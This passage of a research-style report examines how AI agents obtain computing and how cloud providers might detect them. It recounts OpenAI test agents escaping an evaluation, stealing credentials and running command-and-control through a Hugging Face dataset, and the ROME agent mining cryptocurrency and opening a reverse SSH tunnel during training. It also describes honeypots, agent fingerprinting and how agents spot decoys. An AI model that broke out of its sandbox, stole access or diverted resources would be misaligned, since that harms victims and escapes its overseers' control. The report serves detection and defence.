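In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which were running without the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products, were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In its technical report, OpenAI says it did not intend the attack and attributes it to the agents' efforts to solve the evaluation. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

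OpenAI's account is detailed enough to list the main infrastructure the agents used:

| Infrastructure | Owner | How the agents got it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, a server for software packages | OpenAI | Previously unknown weaknesses | Reaching the internet and exchanging messages |
| An account for storing software | A customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Login details exposed online | Storing attack code, stolen credentials and results |
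| An application on the cloud service Modal | A Modal customer | It required no login | Launching attacks and relaying traffic |
| A public dataset on Hugging Face | A Hugging Face user, probably | Probably login details exposed online | Command and control |

The agents bought nothing on this list. OpenAI's evaluation supplied the computing that ran the model, and most of the operational infrastructure came from accounts and programs that other people had left open. For command and control, a script on the compromised machines fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place, so the agents could control Hugging Face's servers through Hugging Face's own website. Ordinary web services can also serve as operational infrastructure. In another case, an agent retrieved stolen credentials by chaining together a public tool for testing web requests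 and a service that takes screenshots of websites.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face amended its account of the incident to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself. According to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, reproduced in Willison (2026), a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped Modal catch the attack, just as it would not help when an account is stolen.

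According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent used the application's environment as its base for the whole campaign. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agent's logs from that environment and used them to work out what had happened.

In May, during unrelated research, agents at OpenAI had come closer to setting up a server of their own. They found six exposed access keys for Hugging Face accounts, and one agent used a key to create a small web proxy on Spaces, Hugging Face's application hosting service. On 19 July, agents in another evaluation used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which distribute incoming internet traffic, in OpenAI's cloud environment. Both cases are provisioning in the ordinary sense, and in both the agents used an existing account.

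OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day responders found that it was compromised at administrator level. OpenAI fixed what it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents were on the public internet again on 8 July.

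Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the campaign to an autonomous agent framework that worked through many short-lived environments and kept moving its command and control. The company did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a new internal alert led it to a store of stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

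### GPUs diverted during training

ROME, an AI agent developed by researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the best case for the view that a cloud provider can notice signs of such activity. The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward as a model attempts tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper, reports that the agent used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Because the connection starts from inside, a firewall that blocks incoming connections may not stop it, and someone outside can then use the tunnel to reach the machine.

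No prompt requested mining or tunnels, and the tasks did not require them. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of letting the agent use tools while it was being optimised for reward. They do not report how much GPU time the mining used, how much money it made, or any spending by the agent. So ROME misused computing that its developers had already provisioned and did not acquire more.

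Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall gave the first warning early one morning, when it flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. The violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

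The provider's firewall detected a problem on the servers but could not show that an AI model was responsible. The developers had records that identified the model, but they had not been looking for mining, so explaining the incident took information from both. Evidence is likely to be divided this way in future incidents. The developers in this case also had every reason to cooperate. If the customer had been a criminal who had told the agent to mine, the firewall might have raised the same alarm, but nobody on the customer's side would have helped to explain it.

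### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

None of these attacks shows an agent renting a server. They show that agents can get computing without buying it, but they are poor evidence of how often agents buy it. Each case is public because something exposed it, such as a careless operator, a decoy, a victim that investigated or a developer with records of its own model. An agent that rented a cheap server on a criminal's instructions, paid on time and attracted no complaints would look like any other customer, and nobody would report it.

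Agents may find it easier to steal access to computing than to buy it, which could also explain the lack of purchases. Leading models are good at hacking, and many credentials and applications are exposed on the internet. An agent may have little reason to go through an identity check when it can use the account of someone who has already passed one. In that case, better checks at sign-up would stop few of the agents seen so far.

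*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which AI systems have already done, from full escape, in which a model runs outside its developer's control. Full escape remains hypothetical. The Hugging Face agents needed little computing of their own because OpenAI was running their models. An escaped agent would presumably have to find computing to run its model, either by stealing GPUs or by paying a provider.

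## What can a cloud provider see when computing is rented?

A cloud provider can see who opened an account, how they paid, which machines they started and how much traffic those machines send, but it usually can't see what the machines are doing. An attacker's GPUs are easiest to notice when the attacker requests them, whereas the cheap servers that carry the attack are easiest to notice once they start sending traffic, which may be too late for an early warning.

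### One rental, from sign-up to complaint

An attacker might need 16 H100s to run a large open-weight model and a few cheap servers to reach victims. To open an account, the attacker gives a name, email address, phone number, billing address and payment card. The provider's website also records an IP address and some browser and device details. Large providers mainly check whether the payment method works, though they may also require a company registration or tax number from business customers.

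The provider can notice that the payment card and the internet address come from different countries, or that the same device opened ten accounts in a week. Travellers and people who use privacy software trigger some of the same signals. An attacker with a stolen identity and a proxy in the victim's city may not trigger any of them.

Next, the customer chooses a region and a type of machine. Large providers usually give new accounts a low limit on GPUs, often zero, and customers who want more have to ask, sometimes explaining what the chips are for. This is probably the best chance to catch model computing, because the attacker has to request scarce hardware and an employee may read the request. A request from a day-old account for 16 H100s in whichever region has them free is worth questioning, though an honest start-up may ask for the same thing. The attacker can rent the cheap servers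 without asking, because they fall within the default limits.

Customers have to go through the provider's control system to start, change or delete a machine, and that system can log the account, login details, time, source address and machine requested for each request. The speed of these requests does little to distinguish an AI agent from ordinary automation, since a short script can also start fifty servers in a minute and companies have automated this work for years.

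A provider can learn more by comparing accounts than by examining each one alone. Suppose an attacker opens twenty accounts and rents one small server on each. No single account stands out, but all twenty servers may start from the same disk image, accept the same login key or run the same set-up script. A careful attacker would vary these details, and an AI agent could do so with almost no effort. The GPUs for one copy of a model are harder to split across accounts, so they will usually appear on one.

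Once the GPU servers are running, the attacker has to load the model. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could download DeepSeek V4 Pro's 893 GB of files in about 12 minutes. The provider can see how much data was downloaded and the address it came from. It can also measure the server's power draw, which is far higher when the GPUs are busy than when they are idle. Training tends to keep the chips busy for long periods, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of requests. A provider might therefore work out that a customer is running a model rather than training one, but it can't tell from power readings whether the requests come from a chatbot's users or from attacking agents.

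The provider can learn more from the cheap servers at this stage. A server that scans a network contacts many addresses and exchanges very little data with each, and the provider can see this pattern without reading the contents of the traffic. Security companies and researchers also scan the internet, so the provider still has to find out who is scanning and whether they have permission.

Finally, the provider may receive complaints. A company under attack can look up which provider owns the attacking address and write to its abuse desk. If a cheap server has drawn no attention until then, the complaint may be the first evidence about it that anyone reviews. The GPU server is unlikely to attract complaints, because it exchanges data only with the attacker's own machines.

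### What the provider may inspect

The records from these steps differ in how freely the provider can use them. The table describes the usual position at a large provider.

| Data | What they show | Provider's access | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | Claimed identity, payment, contact details, sign-up device | Routine, including for fraud checks | Stolen identities, resellers, privacy law |
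| Management logs | Machines started and stopped, login details used, source addresses | Routine, since the provider's own systems create them | How long the provider keeps them; actions inside a machine do not appear |
| Network metadata | Addresses contacted, volume and timing of traffic | Common for security and billing | Proxies and shared services, which hide the real destination |
| Customer content | Files, prompts, programs and the text of messages | Restricted by contract and law | Encryption and customer-held keys |

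Large providers typically promise in their contracts not to look at customer content except to run the service, deal with abuse or obey the law. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 puts tighter limits on sharing stored communications with others than on a provider's own access to them. Federal wiretapping law also lets providers intercept some traffic to protect their rights and property.

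European law is stricter about content. The General Data Protection Regulation generally requires a provider that stores personal data for a customer to handle it as the customer instructs, but it recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process account data. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing on hosts a general duty to monitor what they store.

Encryption can prevent a provider from inspecting a customer's data even where the law allows it. Most traffic between servers is now encrypted, so the provider sees only where it goes and how much there is. Customers can also encrypt their disks with keys that only they hold. Ordinarily a provider could still copy the memory of a running virtual machine, but a technique called confidential computing encrypts that too, and the H100 supports it. Providers advertise confidential computing to honest customers, who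 can use it to hide a model and its prompts from the provider, but an attacker can do the same.

Customers can buy security services that let the provider inspect more, such as the firewall that detected ROME mining cryptocurrency. But a criminal has no reason to turn such a service on.

### From an event to a suspension

Providers rarely publish their fraud rules, because criminals could use them to avoid detection, but automated fraud detection works in broadly the same way everywhere. When a new account requests GPUs, for example, software collects details about the account and the request, such as the account's age, the type of payment card, the country of the address, and the number of other accounts on the same device. A statistical model then combines these details into a risk score.

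A simple score weights each feature by how much more often it appears among abusive accounts than among others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of accounts later closed for abuse had signed up through a proxy, compared with 2% of the rest. Signing up through a proxy then multiplies the odds of abuse by 10. If 30% of abusive accounts and 10% of the rest asked for GPUs on their first day, that multiplies the odds by another 3. Together the two features raise the odds 30-fold if they are independent, but they often aren't. Even after a 30-fold increase, the odds may be low if very few customers are attackers.

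The provider approves a request with a low risk score. If the score is middling, the provider can ask for an identity document or a deposit, or keep the GPU limit at zero for a few days. If the score is high, the provider sends the case to an employee, who can read the customer's explanation, look up the company and compare the account with others. If the explanation isn't credible, the provider suspends the account. The intermediate steps matter because a server starts in minutes, while a review can take hours or days. A provider that keeps the GPU limit at zero during the review loses little if the customer is genuine.

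Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' cyber abilities, analyzed the GTG-1002 campaign in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. It recommends a similar gradual response for AI developers, who would decide in advance how quickly to slow, flag or freeze suspicious accounts.

The hard part is setting the weights, because a provider learns them from past cases, and most of those involve people who don't pay or who mine cryptocurrency on someone else's card. A state-sponsored group that pays its bills and rents a modest number of servers resembles neither. Providers also have very few confirmed examples of AI-run attacks to learn from, and hardly any in which an agent did the renting. A fraud system might still catch such an attacker because of a stolen card or a reused device, but these are signs of ordinary fraud, not of an AI-run attack.

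Amazon's description of MadPot, its network of decoy servers, gives a better idea of what a provider can do against attacks in general. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, MadPot runs tens of thousands of sensors that imitate hundreds of services. When attackers deliver malware to a sensor, Amazon runs the malware in isolation to learn which servers it contacts. The system can turn a finding into protective rules for AWS customers within 30 minutes.

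Amazon credits MadPot with helping to stop 1.3 million outbound denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, in the first quarter of 2023. Amazon also reported nearly a thousand command-and-control servers to the companies hosting them. In one case, it mapped a network of hijacked machines and worked with the host to take down the control servers within 48 hours. These are Amazon's own figures, and they concern conventional attacks that had already begun. MadPot can help warn the next victim, but it doesn't identify attackers when they rent computing.

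### What outsiders can find before an attack

Researchers have tested detecting malicious domain names at the moment of acquisition. *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that assesses a domain when someone registers it. Other reputation systems rely on how people later use the domain, by which time the attacker may already have profited. The system assumes that malicious users register domains differently from legitimate ones, according to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm*.

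PREDATOR uses features of the domain name, its registration history and other domains registered in the same batch, according to *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020), a survey. Random-looking names, names with digits, and hundreds of similar names bought together raise suspicion. *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016), a trade blog's summary of the Wall Street Journal's coverage, reports 22 features and five months of registration logs covering 12.8 million .com and .net domains.

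Researchers later built and deployed a similar system for .eu, the European Union's domain. Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* starts from the hypothesis that malicious actors register domains in bulk over long periods. Fast detection matters because many attackers abandon domains quickly. The paper cites earlier research finding that 60% of malicious domains are active for only one day after registration.

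The .eu researchers tuned the system on one month of past registrations and tested it on the next 11 months. It caught 66% of the registrations that later appeared on blacklists of malicious domains, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. In live use from July 2017 to December 2018, it caught 86%, but the false-positive rate rose to 2.9%. Some of the domains counted as false positives may have been malicious, since blacklists are incomplete. The live period also included some very large campaigns, which may have made the catch rate higher than it would be in a quieter year.

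The approach has since spread. *INFERMAL* (2025) reports that the registries for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious domains during registration, before the domains start working. Few server providers have a similar pause between order and delivery.

More recent data suggest how much time defenders might gain. For *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that pools security companies' scanners. At least five scanners had flagged each domain. Mashood and Nabeel classed 89% as created by attackers rather than hijacked. Among those with usable dates, the median age at first detection was 60 days. Scanners caught 7.4% within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week.

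Mashood and Nabeel's conclusion that defenders have very little time is true for the domains noticed in the first week, but half of the domains took at least two months to be noticed. The figures don't show when each attack began, so some of that half may have sat unused, while others may have done harm for weeks before anyone reported them. Detecting malicious domains at registration would help in both cases if it worked.

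They also report that 77.9% of the attackers' domains came in bulk batches. This overstates the evidence for coordination, because they counted any five malicious domains from the same registrar on the same day as a batch. GNAME, the most abused registrar in their data, sold 147,425 of the domains. Spread evenly over more than three years, that would be over 100 a day, so almost any malicious domain from GNAME would count as part of a batch. The largest batch, 2,168 domains from one registrar on one day, is much stronger evidence of automation.

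Bulk registration is a useful sign of spam and phishing, but an AI-run espionage campaign may need only a few domains. The certificate that Unit 42 found in the Mexican case covered just five subdomains, so PREDATOR's batch features would have had little data to use.

Certificates can also help reveal an attacker's servers. A certificate lets a server prove which domain it belongs to and encrypt its traffic. The authorities that issue certificates record nearly all of them in public logs, because major browsers reject unlogged ones. Anyone can watch the logs for new names that imitate a bank or a ministry. This check misses attackers who avoid suspicious names, and those who use an IP address without a domain name, or someone else's web service, may not need a new certificate.

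Internet scans can also find the servers themselves. A new server that responds like known command-and-control software, or still uses that software's default certificate, may have been set up for an attack that hasn't started. Scanning works best on common tools with default settings. An AI agent that writes its own control software, or changes the settings each time, would leave fewer known patterns for scans to match.

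Attackers can also hide a server behind a large, legitimate service. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten internet addresses hosting the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic for millions of ordinary websites. An outsider who scans those addresses finds Cloudflare's machines and doesn't learn which servers are behind them, but Cloudflare knows where it forwards the traffic.

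### What would mark an AI agent?

None of these methods distinguishes an AI agent from a person or an ordinary script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that finding signatures, or recognisable patterns of agent behaviour, is an open research problem. They propose running agents in controlled attacks to study the traces the agents leave, and collecting data from decoys and real incidents. They also suggest working backwards from what agents need, such as computing, access to an AI model and a way to chain tools together.

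The most concrete indicator that Mittelsteadt and colleagues give is a program that contacts an AI model while it runs. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in 2025, called a model to generate its commands. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider such calls highly anomalous for most legitimate software, which may be true on an office computer or an industrial controller. But the calls are a poor signal for a cloud provider, because its customers routinely run chatbots and programming agents on rented servers.

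Irregular argues that the signs of an AI-run operation appear in sequences of actions. GTG-1002's individual requests to Claude looked like ordinary security work, but over time they covered more of the target, confirmed weaknesses and moved further into its systems. Irregular also points to the way agents check whether a break-in worked. A cloud provider could similarly look for accounts that repeatedly start a server, test it, discard it and try another region. Nobody has shown that attacking agents do this more often than developers with faulty scripts.

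A website operator can sometimes identify the model behind a browsing agent from the actions and timings that the site records. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with 14 candidate models, in a study cited in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). A cloud provider could record the same data on its sign-up page. But agents can disguise themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a survey in which 6 of 30 web-using agents, none of them malicious, imitated human traffic, for example by presenting themselves as the Chrome browser.

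Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that make an attacking agent reveal itself. One decoy offers login keys for a set of electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to name the model it runs on and write several entries for an operator's log. The decoy rejects names in the wrong format and known placeholders, so an agent that starts with a false name often gives the true one later. In 89% of runs, the first plausible name identified the model correctly.

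When an agent gave no usable name, a classifier compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of cases. Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to conceal their identity. The names these models gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

The decoys can also identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. One test leaves a request unanswered and measures how long the harness waits before timing out. Another sends a fake key. Hermes, the assistant that ran in the attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, replaces the middle of such keys before passing them to the model, so a shortened key in a later login attempt identifies Hermes. The tests picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

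These results are impressive for a defender who already knows that an agent is attacking, but less useful to a provider deciding whether to rent someone a server, because the experiment included only agents and the task was to tell them apart. A provider could apply the writing test to customers' explanations of why they want GPUs, but it would probably find that many honest customers had asked Claude or ChatGPT to write them. Agents increasingly rent servers for legitimate purposes, so evidence that an AI system is placing an order is becoming less useful for detecting attackers.

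### Decoys that offer computing

The evidence on real attackers comes mainly from honeypots, which are decoy servers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified a common honeypot to catch AI agents. In the text the server displays, they hid instructions for any language model reading it to run an odd command. Ordinary attack scripts can't interpret such instructions, but a person could follow them, so Reworr and Volkov also measured the time between commands. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type.

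Identifying an AI agent requires testing both whether it follows hidden instructions and how fast it responds. Most ordinary scripts also respond within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone can't distinguish them from agents. In one session, the attacker obeyed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggested that a person was playing along.

Reworr and Volkov ran decoys at ten internet addresses for about three months, recording 8,130,731 attack attempts and identifying 8 possible agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the project had logged more than 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, 3 of which passed both tests. They read the low numbers as a sign that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force.

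That reading needs some caution because the decoys attracted mostly indiscriminate scanning, and a group with a chosen target would have had no reason to visit them. The method also counts only agents that obey the hidden instructions, which developers now train models to resist. Pasquini and colleagues found such instructions unreliable against leading models like Claude Opus 5 and warn that using them reveals the decoy. The count could therefore stay low while the number of agents rises.

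Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoys that imitate resources an agent would need to keep itself running, such as a GPU cluster, a store of cloud login details, a cryptocurrency wallet or a service that checks its customers' identities. They suggest that these decoys could be one of the few early warnings of an agent operating outside human control. A fake computing marketplace would extend the idea to agents that pay for servers rather than steal them. The defender could ask for the same information as a real provider and observe how the customer supplies it.

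No one has published results from a decoy of this kind. The main strength of a honeypot inside a company's network is that nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it, so almost every alarm is worth investigating. A decoy marketplace would lack this strength, because a public website offering cheap H100s during a shortage would attract many honest customers. Its operator would have to tell attackers apart from those customers, as a real provider does, but would be freer to experiment and could ask awkward questions without losing revenue.

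A small trial would be cheap. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that the Palisade honeypot cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run, compared with $11 million to $30 million a year for MadPot. A convincing marketplace would cost more than the Palisade honeypot, because customers who paid for a GPU would soon notice if they didn't get access to one.

Agents may also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of Rouxii, an AI system for penetration testing. It correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% without the list. Well-known decoy software is the easiest to spot from such a list. A real provider could avoid much of the problem by placing a few monitored machines among its ordinary ones, because the sign-up page, prices and servers would all be genuine.

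## How is stolen computing noticed?

Identity checks at sign-up don't stop a thief who takes over an existing cloud account. The provider charges the customer for the thief's use, so the customer may be the first to notice, when the bill arrives. Most of what investigators know about such theft comes from two crimes, cryptojacking and LLMjacking. Cryptojacking is using other people's accounts or machines to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing huge amounts of calculation. LLMjacking is stealing access to commercial large language models (LLMs), such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT.

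### Cryptojacking

Mining cryptocurrency on cloud servers costs more than it earns, so criminals do it only when someone else pays. They abuse free trials or break into paying customers' accounts. Microsoft noted in a 2023 analysis that providers may be able to detect trial abuse, but that mining in a hijacked account is harder to identify because the criminal acts through a legitimate user. Attacks it observed ran up more than $300,000 in computing fees. Nearly all the hijacked accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

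In one of these attacks, the criminal controlled several customers' subscriptions and started GPU servers on them in one region after another, finishing within three hours. Miners have to work fast because they earn nothing until the machines are running. The rush left traces. The user accounts had never started a server before, the victim had never used GPUs, and the servers were in regions where the victim did not normally work.

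Some attackers raised an account's quota, the limit on how many processors it can use, up to a month before starting any servers. Microsoft's investigators treat unexpected increases as one of the first things to look for. Of all the signals in these cases, a quota increase is the closest to a warning at the moment of acquisition. But attackers who lack permission to raise a quota use whatever remains of it, which leaves no request to detect.

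Cryptocurrency mining is easy to recognise because miners usually join a pool, a service that divides the work and the proceeds. Microsoft calls any connection to a pool a strong indication of a break-in. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 that was discovered this way. A company's server for passing requests to AI models on Amazon's cloud had a login service open to the whole internet. The server downloaded mining software and, a few minutes later, began contacting a pool repeatedly. The connections looked like ordinary encrypted web traffic, so the security company Darktrace identified them by their destination, their number and the fact that the server had made no similar connections before. Its analysts then warned the customer.

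The next day, one of the customer's user accounts, which had mostly connected from Amazon's own addresses, became active from Vietnam. Whoever was using it tried to create a new user and tried unsuccessfully to call AI models. Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to link the two events. Traffic from the server revealed the mining, but the second event appeared only in the records of the cloud's management system, so a defender watching only one of these sources would have missed the other event.

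Human review is too slow to stop the fastest thefts. Sysdig (2024), a cloud security company, reported that one group of attackers launched more than 500 mining servers in 20 seconds. At that speed, only an automatic limit, such as a low quota, can keep the loss down.

### LLMjacking

Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. In the first case, which Brucato (2024) describes in *LLMjacking*, attackers with stolen cloud credentials planned to sell access to the victim's models. They tested credentials against ten AI services, using requests that showed whether a model was available without making it answer. They also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. The cloud's management logs recorded these tests anyway, so a customer who reads the logs can find them.

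Brucato also calculated a worst case. An attacker who used Claude 2 at the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions would cost the victim $46,080 a day, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens (500 × 0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4). No one had measured such a loss at the time. Later that year, Sysdig reported a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours.

By November 2026, actual losses had exceeded the calculated ones. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises a report by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business. The two groups found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and bills of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call.

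Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The trade is growing. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* says Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking.

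The available evidence suggests that most buyers of stolen AI access are not hackers. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) examined how people used stolen access in cases where the attackers had not checked whether logging was on. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, often sexual, and one user in Russia was working on a university project. A provider that discovers stolen AI access therefore has little reason to assume that the thief is also attacking someone.

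How soon a victim notices stolen computing seems to depend more on what the victim considers normal use than on the size of the theft. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Over three weeks, attackers used a stolen key to consume $600,000 worth of credits, or roughly $28,600 a day. METR often runs very large experiments, so heavy use did not look odd. An AI developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

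An automatic limit worked much faster in May 2026. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service throttled the account. Many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers. The attacker had at first been unable to use the models and had to gain more permissions, which could have been noticed before the burst began.

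Microsoft discovered another group through the illicit content it was generating with customers' keys. The company noticed this in late July 2024 and only then found that the keys were stolen, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It sued in December. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

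The group had produced thousands of harmful images, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The complaint also lists three people who used the stolen access but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Checking content would have missed these three, and could miss an attacking agent whose requests look like ordinary security work.

### Signals inside a verified customer's account

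Defenders look for stolen accounts with anomaly detection, which compares an account's current activity with its past activity and raises an alert when the two differ too much. Spending is the simplest thing to compare. Suppose a small company spends about $1,000 a day on cloud services and sets an alert at $1,500, and a large one spends $50,000 and sets its alert at $65,000. A thief who starts 16 H100s, at the earlier price of $63.84 an hour for all 16, adds about $1,530 a day. That triggers the small company's alert on the first day but never triggers the large company's. A $10-a-month server for relaying traffic adds about 33 cents a day, too little to trigger either alert.

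Many thieves know that victims watch the bill. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* explains that resellers spread their customers over dozens or hundreds of stolen credentials so that no single victim's use stands out. One reseller's system had 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, another thief kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, and tracked the cost on the victim's billing page.

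Other signals don't depend on the amount of computing, and the table lists the main ones. Its last column is inferred from how AI-run attacks work, because few such attacks on cloud accounts are public.

| Signal | What it looks like in known thefts | Would an AI-run attack produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quota requests | Sudden increases, often for GPUs or in several regions | Probably, if it runs a large model on the account; cheap servers rarely need one |
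| Machine types and regions | The customer's first GPUs, or servers where it does no business | Probably for GPUs; for cheap servers, an attacker can copy the customer's habits |
| Roles, users and keys | A user gains administrator rights, or a new user or key appears | Often, however little computing it takes |
| Spending | A jump within hours | Only if the attack is large compared with the usual bill |
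| Logins | A country where nobody works, or two distant places in quick succession | Yes, unless the attacker uses a proxy near the customer |
| Traffic | Repeated connections to a mining pool | No equally clear sign, since ordinary programs also contact AI models |

New administrator roles deserve particular attention because a thief may need them before taking any computing. They are also easy to disguise. In one of Google's cases, an attacker kept access through an account that looked like an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. Disabling logging can also reveal a thief. Sysdig saw attackers turn off prompt logging, but the management logs still showed who had done it.

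The customer and the provider can each see something that the other can't. The customer knows whether anyone on its staff asked for 50 GPUs in Singapore. The provider can see that several customers' accounts started the same machines in the same order on the same night, as in the attack that Microsoft described. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that cloud platforms warn of unusual costs only if the customer has set up alerts. It also cites Google's advice that security teams, and not only finance departments, should review billing data.

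### Where the likeness to an AI-run attack fails

Miners and resellers earn more the more computing they take, so their thefts tend to become conspicuous. An attacker who wants to get into a ministry's network needs only enough computing for that job, and taking more increases the risk of discovery. The figures above come mostly from the thieves who take the most computing, so an AI-run attack would probably be less visible than they suggest.

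A case from June 2026 shows the difference. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacking tool that used somebody else's model server to make its decisions. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models that doesn't require a password by default. The tool looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tried to break in. It needed hundreds of requests per attack, whereas LLMjackers sent 61,000 requests in three hours during the busiest period that Sysdig had recorded two years earlier.

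Every target in Clark's case was a private practice system, and it is unclear whether the tool's maker meant to use it on real victims. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports a more serious attempt. Between March and May 2026, three operators tried to use the lab's decoy servers to run offensive AI tools, and one aimed his at a French auction site before the decoy blocked him.

Both companies could read the tools' instructions, as Symantec did with Skynet's. The owner of a real server could do the same by recording prompts. But Clark notes that an owner who leaves a server open is usually not watching it, and would see only extra load and an open port. Other researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers. Finding and warning their owners might prevent more misuse than looking for signs of an attack on each server.

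An attacker can also steal operational infrastructure instead of renting it. Microsoft found criminals working from virtual machines inside legitimate customers' accounts. Microsoft recommends looking for logins from cloud addresses that don't belong to the customer. This check could catch an AI agent as easily as a person, and it works even if the stolen server costs almost nothing.

Some direct evidence shows that anomaly detection can reveal attacks run with AI tools. Darktrace investigated a break-in linked to ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a team of AI agents works towards a goal. The attacker used a hijacked user account in a customer's Microsoft cloud to list keys and secrets across many services, then collected more credentials, changed firewall rules and ran scripts on virtual machines. Darktrace had no suspicious server address to match, and only the combination of actions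 pointed to an intrusion. The company sells this kind of detection, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The attack was also well under way when these signs appeared. But the signs did not depend on a large bill, so they are more relevant to AI-run attacks than most signals from cryptocurrency mining.

### Compromised personal devices

Criminals also steal computing from laptops and home computers. In 2022, Microsoft was detecting mining software on hundreds of thousands of devices a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns cryptojacking is still a major threat, despite crypto winter*. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes software that recognises mining programs from the pattern of work on the processor, even when their code is disguised. This method suits mining because mining programs repeat the same calculations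 for hours. An AI model works in bursts, and more people now run models on their own computers for legitimate reasons, so its pattern would be weaker evidence of theft.

The laboratory worm mentioned earlier ran AI models on the computers it infected, and the tool in Clark's case requested several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which a good home computer can run. Splitting one of the largest open-weight models across thousands of hijacked devices is still mostly theoretical. For now, an attacker can steal enough computing for such a model much more easily from a company's cloud account.

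## How often would a warning be right?

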